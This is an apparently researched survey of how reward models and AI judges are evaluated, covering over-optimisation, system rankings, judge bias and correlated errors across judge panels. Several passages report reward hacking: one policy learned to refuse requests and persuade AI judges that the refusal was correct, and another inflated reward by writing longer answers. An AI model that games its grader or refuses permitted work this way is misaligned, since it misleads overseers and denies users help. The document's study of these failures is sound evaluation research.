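They also compared six reward models by using each to train the same small policy, Pythia 2.8B. They measured true quality with a separate reward model, ArmoRM. Five of the six were trained on different data mixtures and correctly ordered 59% to 66% of pairs of the policy's own answers. The sixth was ArmoRM itself with its scores moved closer together, so it ordered every pair correctly but had the lowest reward variance, 0.11 compared with 0.31 to 0.63 for the others. It improved the policy much more slowly than less accurate models did.

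After one pass through the training prompts, reward variance correlated at 0.83 with the gain in true quality, while accuracy on the policy's own answers correlated at −0.28. The negative correlation is weak evidence about ordinary reward models, because one of the six was built to be accurate but to improve the policy slowly. An average of reward variance and accuracy predicted the gain best, with a correlation of 0.94. Accuracy mattered more as training went on, because policies trained on imperfect reward models stopped improving sooner, and some could get worse. In best-of-n selection, by contrast, only the order of the scores matters, so a perfectly accurate reward model is always the best choice.

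### When training finds the grader's mistakes

A benchmark checks a grader on a fixed set of answers, but training keeps changing the answers. Each round makes high-scoring answers more common, including those the grader overrates, so it misjudges more and more answers. The grader's scores keep rising while real quality stalls or falls, which is called over-optimisation or reward hacking.

Some mistakes do more damage than others. In a simplified model of training, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, show that an answer gains ground at a rate of

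(probability of the answer) × (its score − the policy's average score).

Suppose a policy gives a bad answer (worth 0) 50% of the time, a mediocre one (worth 0.6) 45% of the time, and the best one (worth 1) 5% of the time. With correct scores, the average is 0.32. The mediocre answer's probability grows at a rate of 0.126 and the best answer's at only 0.034, so training first moves the policy towards the mediocre answer and may hold it there for a long time. If a grader wrongly scores the mediocre answer 0, the average drops to 0.05. The best answer's probability then grows at a rate of 0.048, and the mediocre answer becomes less likely. This mistake helps the policy, even though it would lower the grader's benchmark score.

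Other mistakes, such as a wrong score for an answer the policy almost never gives, make little difference, at least over a limited period of training. Shang and colleagues devised versions of pairwise accuracy that account for how much harm each mistake does. These usually predicted the results of training better than plain accuracy did, but the correlation could still be weak.

In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested whether a judge's agreement with a trusted judge predicts what happens in training. Their trusted judge, or "gold-standard" judge, was the large model gpt-oss-120b. They trained smaller Qwen3 judges to imitate it, some of which gave a score immediately while others reasoned first. Most of the reasoning judges learned from the gold judge's reasoning as well as its scores. They then used the small judges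 to train policies and scored the resulting policies with the gold judge. They measured agreement as Krippendorff's alpha multiplied by 100.

| Judge used in training | Agreement with the gold judge | Gold judge's view of the policy |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Collapses |
| 14B, no reasoning, with the gold judge's rubrics | 89.7 | Collapses |
| 4B, reasoning learned from the gold judge | 85.9 | Rises to a high score |
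| 8B, reasoning learned from the gold judge | 89.3 | Rises to a high score |
| 8B, reasoning learned without the gold judge's examples | 86.0 | Collapses |

Agreement did not predict which training runs succeeded. The judge with the highest agreement led to collapse, and two judges with agreement of about 86 had opposite results. Liu and colleagues do not report a correlation, but these five cases show that a judge with slightly higher agreement can produce a worse result. In every case, the judge used in training gave the policy increasingly high scores, so those scores did not reveal the failures.

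The successes were also misleading. The researchers read the answers of a Llama 3.1 8B policy trained by the 4B reasoning judge and found that it had learned to refuse requests and persuade AI judges that the refusal was correct. The trick also worked on GPT-4.1, which was not used in the training. On the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard, a benchmark that uses AI judges, the policy beat the baseline model about 90% of the time. The gold judge's scores had risen slowly for 700 to 1,000 training steps and then sharply, probably when the policies discovered such tricks. A short trial, or any check that relied only on another AI judge, would have missed the problem.

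### How well have benchmarks predicted training results?

The strongest evidence that benchmark scores predict training results comes from a 2024 study by Frick and colleagues. They trained nine copies of Llama 3.1 8B, each with a different reward model, and collected 12,190 votes on the copies' answers from Chatbot Arena users. A reward model's pairwise accuracy on earlier human votes correlated at 0.77 with the rating of the copy it trained. Using accuracy in the reward model's weaker categories instead of its average accuracy raised the correlation to 0.80, perhaps because training exploits any weak spot. Scores on the older RewardBench correlated negatively with the ratings.

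With nine graders, the 95% confidence interval around 0.77 runs from about 0.22 to 0.95. The training method also limited the harm a flawed reward model could do. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) learns from pairs of better and worse answers that the reward model has picked in advance, so the policy has little opportunity to find the reward model's mistakes during training. Even so, four of the nine copies ended slightly below the untrained model's rating, though within the margin of error. One of those four was trained using Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, which won the competition on selected disagreements described earlier.

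Results are weaker for methods that generate new answers during training. *RewardBench 2* (2025) lists nine strong reward models, all well matched to the policy, whose benchmark scores span almost 19 points (49.8 to 68.5). After training with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard RLHF algorithm, the policies' scores spanned only about one point (59.5 to 60.7), and the correlation between the two sets of scores is −0.26. For best-of-n selection the correlation is 0.71, but much of it comes from the reward model with the lowest benchmark score, which also selected worst.

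*Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), a report on training reasoning models, found that RewardBench scores reflected the overall quality of reward models, but a higher score did not always lead to a better policy. Vulnerability to reward hacking mattered more than the score. With a 7B reward model, the policy increased its reward largely by writing longer answers. A 72B reward model kept answer length much more stable and gave better results.

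Correlations across so few graders can depend on a single case. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared two judges, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, that scored within 0.6 points of each other on three benchmarks, and used each to train the same Qwen3-8B policy. The policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving on tests of mathematics, coding and general tasks, while the one trained with RRM-32B collapsed.

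Lai and colleagues trace the difference to the judges' explanations. In their example, a judge correctly prefers a sympathetic answer to a cold one, but only because the sympathetic answer uses bullet points. A policy trained by such a judge would learn to write bullet points. They had Gemini 3 Pro write a reference explanation for each benchmark pair and check the judges' explanations against it. On one benchmark, 59% of RRM-32B's correct verdicts had unsound explanations, compared with 40% of Qwen3-14B's.

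Across seven judges, ordinary accuracy correlated only 0.22 to 0.38 with training results, depending on the benchmark. A stricter measure, the share of verdicts with both the right choice and a sound explanation, correlated 0.92 to 0.96. But much of this contrast comes from one judge, RRM-32B. Among the other six, whose scores Lai and colleagues list, the correlation is 0.65 to 0.81 for ordinary accuracy and 0.81 to 0.92 for the stricter measure. The stricter measure still looks better, but ordinary accuracy looks much more useful than it did across all seven. The stricter measure can't be applied to reward models that return only a number, because they give no explanation to check.

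In a similar case, *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a grader prefers answers that suit a particular user's needs. The researchers ranked six reward models on this benchmark, then used each to pick the best of 16 answers and to train a small policy with PPO. The benchmark ranking had a rank correlation of 0.26 with the selection results and 0.37 with the training results. A random ordering of six graders would match the selection results at least as well about a third of the time, and the training results about a quarter of the time.

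The evidence about whether benchmark scores predict how well a grader selects and trains comes from only six graders. Ma and colleagues describe the ranking as statistically robust because they tested each reward model on hundreds of pairs, but more pairs only make each grader's benchmark score more precise. One of the six, InternLM2-1.8B, scored lowest on the benchmark but came second in both selection and training. Without it, the correlations would be 0.70 for selection and 0.90 for training. The top scorer on the benchmark came first in both. Two of the other reward models left the PPO policy worse, on average, than before training.

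### Matching the measure to the use

Graders for best-of-n selection should be compared on recovery, using the intended n and answers from the model that the grader will be used with. If that would take too many labels, a reasonable substitute is within-prompt correlation, or pairwise accuracy on similar answers with ties counted as half correct. Overall correlation is adequate for comparing judges only if they have scored the same answers, and it is a poor guide to how much the better judge will help.

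For training, the first check is pairwise accuracy together with reward variance, both measured on answers from the policy that the grader will train. These measurements show whether the policy can start to learn in the right direction, but not what it will have learned after a thousand steps, so the leading candidates also need a trial run of realistic length. During the run, people or programs should check answers from several stages, because even a stronger AI judge may overrate the same bad answers as the grader.

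General benchmarks are still a cheap way to decide which graders to try. They predict a grader's performance in selection better than in training, and they predict training results better when the method gives the policy little chance to exploit the grader. But each of these correlations is based on at most nine graders, and some change greatly when one grader is left out, so a lead of a few benchmark points is not enough to choose one reward model over another for training.

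## Does the better judge of single answers also rank AI systems better?

The better judge of single answers often ranks AI systems better too, but not reliably. Developers who compare systems need the right order, and a judge can get many single verdicts wrong and still produce it. The ranking depends on how the judge's errors are spread across the systems as well as on how many it makes.

### From verdicts to a ranking

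The simplest way to rank systems is to average the scores a judge gives each system's answers. If the judge compares answers instead, each system gets either a win rate, the share of its comparisons that it wins, or a strength from the Bradley–Terry model, which accounts for the strength of its opponents. Gao, Liu and colleagues (2025) tried these methods with 12 judges and 18 systems in *Re-evaluating Automatic LLM System Ranking for Alignment with Human Preference*. Win rates and Bradley–Terry strengths gave mostly the same order when the judges compared every pair of systems.

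Comparing every pair of 18 systems on 500 prompts, in both orders, takes 153,000 verdicts. Comparing each system with one fixed reference system takes fewer verdicts and worked about as well for most strong judges.

The rule for combining scores matters more for a judge that gives most answers similar scores. On one set of prompts, Llama 3.1 70B's average scores had a rank correlation of only 0.56 with the human ranking of the systems. Turning the same scores into wins and losses on each prompt raised the correlation to 0.88, because even small differences between answers to the same prompt then counted in full.

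### Why one-sided errors survive averaging

Suppose system X gives the better answer on 600 of 1,000 prompts and system Y on the other 400. Judge P is right on 80% of the prompts, but all its errors favour Y. Judge Q is right on only 65%, but its error rate is the same whichever system gave the better answer.

| | X wins | Y wins |
|---|---|---|
| Correct verdicts | 600 | 400 |
| Judge P, 80% accurate | 400 | 600 |
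| Judge Q, 65% accurate | 530 | 470 |

P wrongly gives Y 200 of X's wins, which reverses the order, and using more prompts makes that wrong order more likely. Q wrongly gives Y 210 of X's wins but also gives X 140 of Y's, so most of its errors cancel out. The remaining errors shrink X's lead, so Q needs more prompts than a perfect judge would to rank X first reliably. Q would put X first about 73% of the time on 100 random prompts and about 97% of the time on 1,000.

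A judge's errors can change the ranking of systems only if they shift some systems' scores more than others. Dorner and colleagues prove that if a judge agrees with the true labels on a share r of each system's answers, its estimate of a system's score can be off by as much as 1 − r in either direction. In the worst case, it overrates the weaker system and underrates the stronger one by that amount, which reverses any true gap smaller than 2(1 − r). That limit is 40 percentage points at 80% agreement and two points at 99%, and leading systems are often only a few points apart.

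A judge's errors can favor worse systems simply because the judge is weaker than the systems it marks. Suppose a judge marks yes/no questions against its own answers, and two systems correctly answer every question the judge does, plus some it gets wrong. Each extra right answer contradicts the judge and counts as a mistake, so the better system gets the lower score. When Dorner and colleagues marked ten leading models against the answers of Llama 3 70B, which gets 79% of the MMLU knowledge test right, the ranking was badly out of order, though not fully reversed.

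Judges may also favour particular kinds of system. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, found that judges from four open-weight model families each favoured their own family, by 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points. They measured this by comparing different judges on the same family's answers, because a common statistic for self-preference mostly reflected how good each family was. In a test of search systems, *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (2025) found that AI judges ranked every ranker built on a language model above "oracle" rankers that human assessors had ranked higher.

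Collecting more answers does not remove such a preference. On one benchmark in *CyclicJudge* (2026), the flip rate between a single judge's ranking and the whole panel's stayed between 49% and 51%, however many answers the judge scored.

### JuStRank's comparison of 48 judges

The largest test of judges as rankers of systems is by Gera, Boni and colleagues (2024), in *JuStRank*. They collected answers from 63 systems to the same 500 prompts and had 48 judge set-ups score them. Eight of these were reward models. The other 40 were ten language models, each prompted in four ways:

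- give a score from 0 to 100;
- choose one of five ratings, from "Very Bad" to "Very Good";
- say whether the answer is good, with the probability of "yes" as the score;
- compare the answer with one from an older version of GPT-4, on a five-step scale.

The reference was a ranking from about 300,000 Chatbot Arena votes, which covered 59 of the systems. Gera and colleagues measured agreement with Kendall's τ:

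τ = (C − D) / (C + D),

where C is the number of pairs of systems that both rankings put in the same order and D is the number that they put in opposite orders. The best set-up, Qwen2.5 72B with the five ratings, reached a τ of 0.83, so it ordered about 91% of the pairs as the voters did. Several small reward models did almost as well as much larger language models.

The prompt's format mattered nearly as much as the choice of model. Comparing each answer with the older GPT-4's gave an average τ of 0.71, below the 0.75 for scores and the 0.74 for ratings. This seems to contradict the evidence that judges compare answers better than they score them. The five-step scale used for the comparisons may explain the result, since Gao and colleagues found that such comparisons generally rank systems worse than plain win-or-lose ones.

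Ten of the judges also had scores on RewardBench, and those with higher scores were not always better at ranking systems. This evidence is only suggestive, because the prompts differed slightly and developers may have tuned newer reward models to RewardBench. Gao and colleagues found a similar mismatch when they used the same prompts, answers and human verdicts for both measures. They ranked the judges by accuracy on single pairs and then by how well the judges ranked systems, and the two orders differed substantially.

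Gera and colleagues then measured two traits that a test on single answers can't reveal. The first is *decisiveness*, a judge's tendency to exaggerate the gap between two systems. They fitted a curve with one parameter, α, that converts the human win rate for each pair of systems into the judge's win rate. At α = 1 the two rates are equal. At α = 2, a system that beats another in 80% of human votes wins about 90% of the judge's verdicts, and at α = 4 about 97%. Decisiveness doesn't change the order of the systems, and it makes that order detectable with fewer answers.

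The second trait is *system-specific bias*, the judge's win rate for a system minus the human win rate, averaged over opponents, after using the fitted curve to remove the effect of decisiveness. The standard deviation of these biases across systems, δ, measures how unevenly a judge treats them.

| Judge and format | τ | Decisiveness α | Bias δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 72B, five ratings | 0.82 | 4.76 | 0.079 |
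| Mistral Large, five ratings | 0.81 | 5.47 | 0.086 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, probability of "yes" | 0.74 | 0.60 | 0.061 |
| Eurus-RM-7B, reward model | 0.63 | 2.49 | 0.138 |
| Mistral Large, probability of "yes" | 0.37 | 1.17 | 0.123 |

The values of τ here come from Bradley–Terry strengths, so Qwen's is slightly below its best. Llama 3.1 8B had the smallest bias of all 48 set-ups but did not separate the systems clearly, while Eurus-RM-7B was fairly decisive but biased for or against particular systems. Across the 48 set-ups, τ had a correlation of 0.55 with α and −0.56 with δ, and α and δ were almost uncorrelated.

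Most judges shared some biases. Many ranked Athene-70B first, well above where voters placed it, and they typically ranked one version of GPT-4 38th, while voters ranked it 27th. Adding more judges of the same kind would not correct such errors. Self-preference was inconsistent. Llama 3 70B favoured its own answers by 14 or 15 points when Gera and colleagues used its scores and ratings, but not at all when they used its probability of answering "yes".

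In JuStRank, the voters and the judges evaluated different answers to different prompts because the Arena data did not include the texts, so some of the measured bias may come from that difference.

### Why close systems are harder to rank

Brocai and Becker (2026) argue in *Pair Difficulty Matters* that a judge's contradictory verdicts and its disagreements with people both concentrate on pairs whose members are similar in quality, which matter least for recovering the human ranking. This helps explain why weak judges sometimes rank well. Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues (2024) found in *Judging the Judges* that cheap judges, and even simple word matching, ranked models about as well as judges that agreed with people far more often.

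That is of little help to a developer comparing two versions of one model, where all the candidates are close. Gao and colleagues recalculated τ using only pairs of systems with similar Arena ratings, excluding pairs that voters could not separate. For GPT-4o on one set of prompts, τ fell by 0.25 when the ratings differed by at most about 40 points, a gap at which the stronger system wins about 56% of votes.

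AI judges' choice of the best system is usually more reliable than their ranking of the rest. When the same judges repeated the same evaluations in *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026), first place never changed, but verdicts on close calls flipped about 40% of the time. In a medical study, *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (2026), AI judges generally agreed with specialists on the best system but not on the order of the rest. The AI judges also reported larger winning margins than the specialists did, much like JuStRank's decisive judges.

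### Han and Kim's test on human-voted battles

Han and Kim (2026), in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, removed the mismatch in JuStRank by giving judges the same answers people had voted on. They used 4,000 Chatbot Arena battles (voted comparisons) from 2025, covering nine systems and 33 pairs of systems. Five judges saw each battle with the answers in both orders, and contradictory verdicts counted as ties.

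Han and Kim preregistered the study, fixing their hypotheses and analysis before they collected the main results. They predicted low agreement on single verdicts but high agreement on rankings, with a median τ above 0.8. Agreement on single verdicts was low, with a median kappa of 0.22, but the median τ was 0.67, lower than they had predicted.

| Judge | Kappa | τ | Pairs of systems in the voters' order, of 36 |
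|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.30 | 0.89 | 34 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.27 | 0.89 | 34 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.22 | 0.67 | 30 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.20 | 0.67 | 30 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.05 | 0.17 | 21 |

The kappas understate how well the judges agreed with voters. Han and Kim left out battles that voters had called a tie, so every tie by a judge counts as a disagreement, and the judges called ties in 12% to 22% of battles. Judging from the kappas, when the judges picked a winner, Luna matched the voter about 54% of the time and Flash-Lite about 70%. In this study, the judges that agreed more with single votes also ranked the systems better, and a kappa of only 0.30 was enough for a good ranking.

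Two small, cheap judges, Haiku and Flash-Lite, matched the voters better than the larger Opus and Sonnet did. This shows that their preferences are closer to Arena users', but not that their verdicts are more often correct. Larger models may weigh correctness more and presentation less than casual voters do, but Han and Kim did not test this.

The small judges may also have benefited from which companies' systems they favored. Voters put Google's and OpenAI's systems in the first four places and Anthropic's in the last three. Compared with voters, Haiku and Flash-Lite scored Google's and OpenAI's systems 10 to 16 points higher and Anthropic's 10 or 11 points lower, which widened the gaps between them. The wider gaps could reflect decisiveness, which Han and Kim do not separate from bias, or a real preference that happened to match the voters' ranking. If they reflect a preference, the same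 judges could do worse where Anthropic's systems lead. Luna scored Anthropic's systems 25 points higher than voters did, which moved the voters' last three up in its ranking.

With only nine systems, the difference between a τ of 0.89 and one of 0.67 is just four pairs of systems. Each judge's τ was within the range that randomly placed disagreements would produce, so the rankings alone can't show whether the errors were one-sided. The judges' preferences for particular providers are better evidence that they were. Luna ran with its reasoning switched off, while Opus and Sonnet reasoned briefly, so Luna's poor result may not hold with reasoning on.

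### Does a second provider's judge confirm the result?

A team without human labels may repeat a comparison with a judge from another provider and trust the result if the two judges agree. Han and Kim tested this with the three cheap judges on the 23 pairs of systems for which the voters' preference was statistically significant. *Precision* is the share of a judge's significant conclusions that match the voters' preference, and *coverage* is the share of the 23 pairs for which the judge reaches a significant conclusion.

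| Source of the conclusion | Precision | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Haiku alone | 22 of 23 | 100% |
| Flash-Lite alone | 22 of 23 | 100% |
| Luna alone | 7 of 14 | 61% |
| Haiku and Flash-Lite agree | 22 of 23 | 100% |
| Luna and either of the others agree | 7 of 8 | 35% |

Requiring two judges to agree raised precision from 0.80 to 0.90 on average, but all of the gain came from discarding Luna's mistakes. Requiring Haiku and Flash-Lite to agree did not raise precision, because their one wrong conclusion was the same. Pairing either of them with Luna left 15 of the 23 comparisons without a conclusion and gave slightly lower precision than using Haiku or Flash-Lite alone. A second judge can therefore expose an unreliable one, but agreement between two judges does not show that they are right.

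### How many verdicts a judge needs

Han and Kim also drew repeated samples of 25, 50 and 100 battles for each of the 23 pairs of systems where voters preferred one system by at least 60 to 40. They looked for the smallest sample size at which at least 95% of samples favoured the same system as the full set of votes. With human votes, 25 battles were enough for 15 pairs, 50 for another seven and 100 for the remaining one.

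Haiku and Flash-Lite each needed only 25 verdicts per pair to reach the voters' conclusion on 22 of the 23 pairs, and never reached it on the other. This was often fewer than the number of human votes needed, because their verdicts varied less than individual votes. Even with the largest samples, Sonnet failed to reach the voters' conclusion on six pairs, Opus on eight and Luna on 16. Where a judge failed, its win rate favoured the wrong system or was too close to 50%, so money for more verdicts would be better spent on human votes that show which judge to use. All the judging in the study cost only about $157.

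### When all the judges disagree with the voter

The three cheap judges often disagreed with the voter on the same battles. All three disagreed with the voter on 15.8% of the 2,351 battles in which they all picked a winner. If their disagreements had been independent, the figure would have been 3.5%.

This is weaker evidence of shared mistakes than it seems, because each battle has only one vote. Suppose that 20% of votes go against the answer most users would prefer, and that three judges each pick that answer 90% of the time, with independent errors. All three judges would then contradict the vote in about 15% of battles, compared with only 2% if their disagreements with the vote were independent of each other. Unusual votes alone can therefore produce a pattern like the one Han and Kim found.

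Two of their other results suggest that unusual votes explain a good part of the judges' joint disagreements with voters. The three judges shared only one wrong conclusion across the 23 pairs of systems, and individual voters' quirks average out in those comparisons. Joint disagreements were also rarer when voters had a clearer favourite. Collecting several votes on each battle would help separate unusual votes from errors the judges share.

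## What changes when graders make the same mistakes?

When graders share mistakes, a panel of them is less reliable than its size suggests, and their agreement is weaker evidence that a verdict is correct. If one of them supplies the reference labels, graders that share its mistakes score higher than they should. The one benefit is that a tester can more easily detect which of two graders is better.

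### Measuring how far errors overlap

To measure the overlap, write a 1 for each item on which a grader contradicts the reference label and a 0 for each item on which it matches. The phi coefficient, φ, is the correlation between two graders' error records:

φ = (s − e₁e₂) / √(e₁(1 − e₁) × e₂(1 − e₂)),

where e₁ and e₂ are the graders' error rates and s is the share of items that both get wrong. Suppose two graders each get 200 of 1,000 yes/no items wrong.

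| | Second grader right | Second grader wrong |
|---|---|---|
| First grader right | 704 | 96 |
| First grader wrong | 96 | 104 |

Independent errors would coincide on about 40 items. These coincide on 104, so φ is (0.104 − 0.04) / 0.16 = 0.40.

Graders' errors overlap partly because some items are harder than others. If two graders each err on 5% of the easy half of a test and 35% of the hard half, the correlation between their errors (φ) is 0.14 even if the errors are independent within each half.

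Wrong reference labels also raise φ, because every grader that was right on a mislabeled item is marked wrong. Unusual votes may have had the same effect in Han and Kim's study. If 10% of yes/no labels are wrong at random, two graders that are each right on 90% of items and make independent errors will have a measured φ of 0.39 instead of 0. When Li, Yu and Li (2026) built their reference from five human labels per item instead of 100 in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, their estimate of the panel's diversity fell by a fifth on one task and by a third on two others, although no judge had changed a verdict.

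The remaining cause is shared bias. Judges trained on similar text and feedback may favor the same wrong answer. To tell these causes apart, a tester can calculate φ within groups of equally hard items, have people recheck the labels that both graders contradict, and see whether the graders chose the same wrong answer.

### How many independent votes is a panel worth?

Suppose k judges have equally variable errors, with variance v, and every pair has the same φ. The average of their error records then has variance

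(v / k) × (1 + (k − 1)φ).

For n independent judges the variance would be v / n. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of votes:

n = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ).

The denominator is the same design effect that applies to test items sharing a prompt, with judges in place of items. For nine judges with an average φ of 0.391, n is 9 / 4.128 = 2.18, so they are equal to about 2.18 independent votes. With the same average φ, five judges would equal 1.95 votes and 32 would equal 2.44. Adding more judges can't raise the total above 1/φ, or about 2.6. Roughly halving φ to 0.2 would raise the total for nine judges to 3.5 votes, so adding one judge that errs on different items can help more than adding several that err on the same ones.

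The formula gives the amount of noise in the panel's average, not the panel's accuracy. The ceiling holds only if new judges' errors overlap with the panel's as much as the existing members' errors overlap with each other.

### Kohli's test of nine judges

The figure of 0.391 comes from *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026). Nine language models from seven families read 1,000 pairs of sentences from the MNLI dataset and decided whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. The reference answer for each pair was the majority label from 100 people. Kohli repeated the test on SNLI, which uses the same task; on AlphaNLI, where the judge picks the more likely of two explanations; and on 1,000 answer pairs from RewardBench.

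Kohli also estimated what independent judges would have achieved. Kohli measured how often each judge gave each label when a particular label was correct, separately for items on which people disagreed a little, moderately or a lot, and then simulated each judge's votes independently at those rates.

| | MNLI | SNLI | AlphaNLI | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average φ | 0.391 | 0.354 | 0.328 | 0.440 |
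| Effective votes | 2.18 | 2.35 | 2.48 | 1.99 |
| Panel's majority vote | 72.0% | 77.7% | 88.7% | 92.7% |
| Best member | 71.8% | 84.2% | 91.2% | 95.5% |
| Predicted for independent judges | 94.0% | 91.7% | 96.3% | 99.5% |

The panel fell 7 to 22 points short of the prediction for independent judges. It beat its best member on only one dataset, by two items in 1,000.

Disagreement among people explains little of the overlap in the judges' errors. When Kohli shuffled each judge's errors among items on which people disagreed to a similar degree, the average φ on MNLI dropped from 0.391 to 0.060. But the shuffle controls only for what people find hard, so some of the remaining overlap could come from items that are hard only for models. The errors also show a shared bias. All nine judges were wrong on 51 items, and on 26 of these the panel wrongly chose "contradiction", which was the right label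 for only 165 of the 1,000 items.

Probably no real panel can reach the predicted 94%, because the majority label is sometimes close to arbitrary. On 22 of those 51 items, fewer than half the people chose the most common label. A judge could understand both sentences perfectly and still not know which label people would choose most often.

All nine judges gave the same verdict on 319 items, and they were wrong on 29 of them (9%). If their errors had been independent, they would have been wrong on about 0.02% of the items where they all agreed. Unanimity was still informative, since the panel was right on 91% of these items and only 63% of the others.

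Changing the wording of the prompt, the order of the labels or the randomness of sampling left the effective number of votes between 2.15 and 2.18. Asking the judges to reason step by step lowered it to 1.94 and the panel's accuracy to 69.2%. Combining models from different developers didn't help much either. The three pairs of judges with the most similar errors each combined models from different companies. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest φ, at 0.60, compared with 0.44 for OpenAI's two models. A panel of the best model from each family had only 1.93 effective votes.

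### Can reweighting the votes recover the loss?

Kohli tried three ways of combining the votes. Weighting each judge by its accuracy raised the panel's score on MNLI by 0.2 points and changed nothing on the other datasets. The Dawid–Skene method, which estimates each judge's error pattern from the votes alone, closed 10.5% of the gap to independent voting on AlphaNLI but lowered accuracy on MNLI. Weights chosen to minimise correlated error closed 21% of the gap on RewardBench and made the panel worse on AlphaNLI. Kohli concludes that no weighting scheme can make up for correlated judges, and that stable methods close at most 11% of the gap.

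That conclusion is too strong. On MNLI, for example, accuracies ranged from 64% to 72%, so weights proportional to accuracy were almost equal and could hardly have changed the result. Giving all the weight to the best member is also a weighting scheme, and by Kohli's figures it would have closed between a third and nearly half of the gap on SNLI, AlphaNLI and RewardBench. Finding the best member requires reference labels, but so did Kohli's accuracy weights.

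Adding judges helps less when they make the same mistakes. Li, Yu and Li ran 32 judges on the same three language tasks and got 1.97 to 2.23 effective votes. They also measured how closely the panel's mix of verdicts matched the mix of human labels. The 32 judges matched it as well as 2.3 to 3.8 randomly chosen people would. On a set of comments rated for toxicity, a different panel of 32 did as well as 1.5 people.

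### When a panel still helps

The case for panels comes from *Replacing Judges with Juries* (Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues, 2024), which pooled the verdicts of three small models, Command R, Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-3.5, and compared the panel with GPT-4. In the question-answering tests, judges checked answers against a reference answer. The scores below are Cohen's kappa with human verdicts, except in the last row, which gives Kendall's τ with the Chatbot Arena ranking of systems.

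| | GPT-4 | Best panel member | Panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 0.627 | 0.749 | 0.763 |
| TriviaQA | 0.841 | 0.902 | 0.906 |
| HotpotQA | 0.830 | 0.873 | 0.867 |
| Arena ranking | 0.667 | 0.730 | 0.778 |

The panel cost less than a seventh as much as GPT-4 and agreed with people more closely on every row. Part of its lead came from GPT-4's poor prompt. On Natural Questions, telling GPT-4 not to overthink raised its kappa from 0.627 to 0.725, still below the panel's.

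How evenly matched the judges were explains the two studies' different results better than Kohli's account does. Kohli says that Verga and colleagues compared their panel with the average judge, but the panel also beat its best member, by small margins, on three of the four rows. Three judges that are each right 80% of the time, with independent errors, reach 89.6% by majority vote. If one is right 90% of the time and the other two 75%, still with independent errors, the majority reaches exactly 90%, which is no better than the best judge alone. If the two weaker judges also share errors, they outvote the stronger one more often when it is right, and the panel does worse than that judge. The kappas of Verga and colleagues' judges on Natural Questions ranged only from 0.726 to 0.749, while Kohli's best judge on SNLI was 6.5 points ahead of the whole panel.

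Whether pooling helps also depends on the type of error. A judge that favours its own company's systems can be offset by one that favours another's, and Verga and colleagues found that the panel's scores for different systems deviated less from human scores than any single judge's did. Pooling can't cancel a mistake that every judge makes. The reference answers in their question-answering tests also left less room for such mistakes, because the judges only had to check whether an answer matched the reference.

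A panel is also useful when nobody knows which member is best. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was Kohli's best judge on SNLI and RewardBench, but a team that chose it based on those results would have scored 68.3% on MNLI, compared with 72.0% for the panel's majority vote.

The most accurate individual judges may not make the best panel. Li, Yu and Li started with the top five or seven of their 32 judges and replaced up to two of them with judges ranked 15th or lower. The best replacements raised accuracy by 0.1 to 1.1 points and made the panel's errors more diverse. Some of this gain is probably luck, because they tried thousands of panels and measured the winner's accuracy on the same items they used to choose it.

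### Stronger models share more errors

Newer judges may still make the same mistakes as one another. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to the multiple-choice questions of MMLU. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen wrong answers at random. On a harder set of questions, answered by 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company agreed more often when wrong, as did pairs of accurate models from different companies.

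Random picking is a weak baseline because some wrong options are more plausible than others. Mistakes in the answer key could also explain part of the trend. When the key is wrong, two models that both give the right answer are counted as sharing an error, and this will happen most often with accurate models.

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) introduces CAPA, a measure that counts two graders as agreeing only when they give the same answer. φ also treats them as alike when they choose different wrong answers. CAPA has the same form as Cohen's kappa, but observed agreement is the chance that two models give the same answer if each samples from its own probabilities. Expected agreement is the chance that two independent models would give the same answer if they had the same accuracies as the pair being compared and spread their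 errors evenly over the wrong options. By this measure too, models' errors became more similar as the models became more capable.

### AI-made reference labels favour similar graders

Many tests take their reference labels from an AI judge. For yes/no items, a grader's agreement with such a reference is

1 − e_R − e_G + 2s,

where e_R and e_G are the true error rates of the reference and the grader, and s is the share of items that both get wrong. One more percentage point of shared error therefore raises a grader's score as much as two points of real accuracy.

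As with human labels, the worse grader can therefore score higher. If the reference judge is wrong on 15% of items, a grader that is wrong on 12%, independently of the reference, agrees with it on 76.6%. A grader that is wrong on 16%, but makes the same errors as the reference on 10% of items, agrees with it on 89%. The φ between the worse grader and the reference is 0.58, about the same as between Claude and Gemini in Kohli's panel.

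Kim and colleagues found the same effect when they used leading models' answers as the key for MMLU. Each judge overrated models weaker than itself and underrated stronger ones. It often overrated weaker models by more if they came from its own company. Goel and colleagues had nine judges mark free-text answers to 8,707 difficult questions without giving the judges reference answers. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of Qwen2.5-7B's answers correct and 67% of Llama 3.1 70B's, although Llama was ten points more accurate on the multiple-choice version. Across 39 models, every judge gave higher scores to models with errors similar to its own. After controlling for accuracy, the correlations between score and similarity were 0.35 to 0.65, and generally lower for the larger judges.

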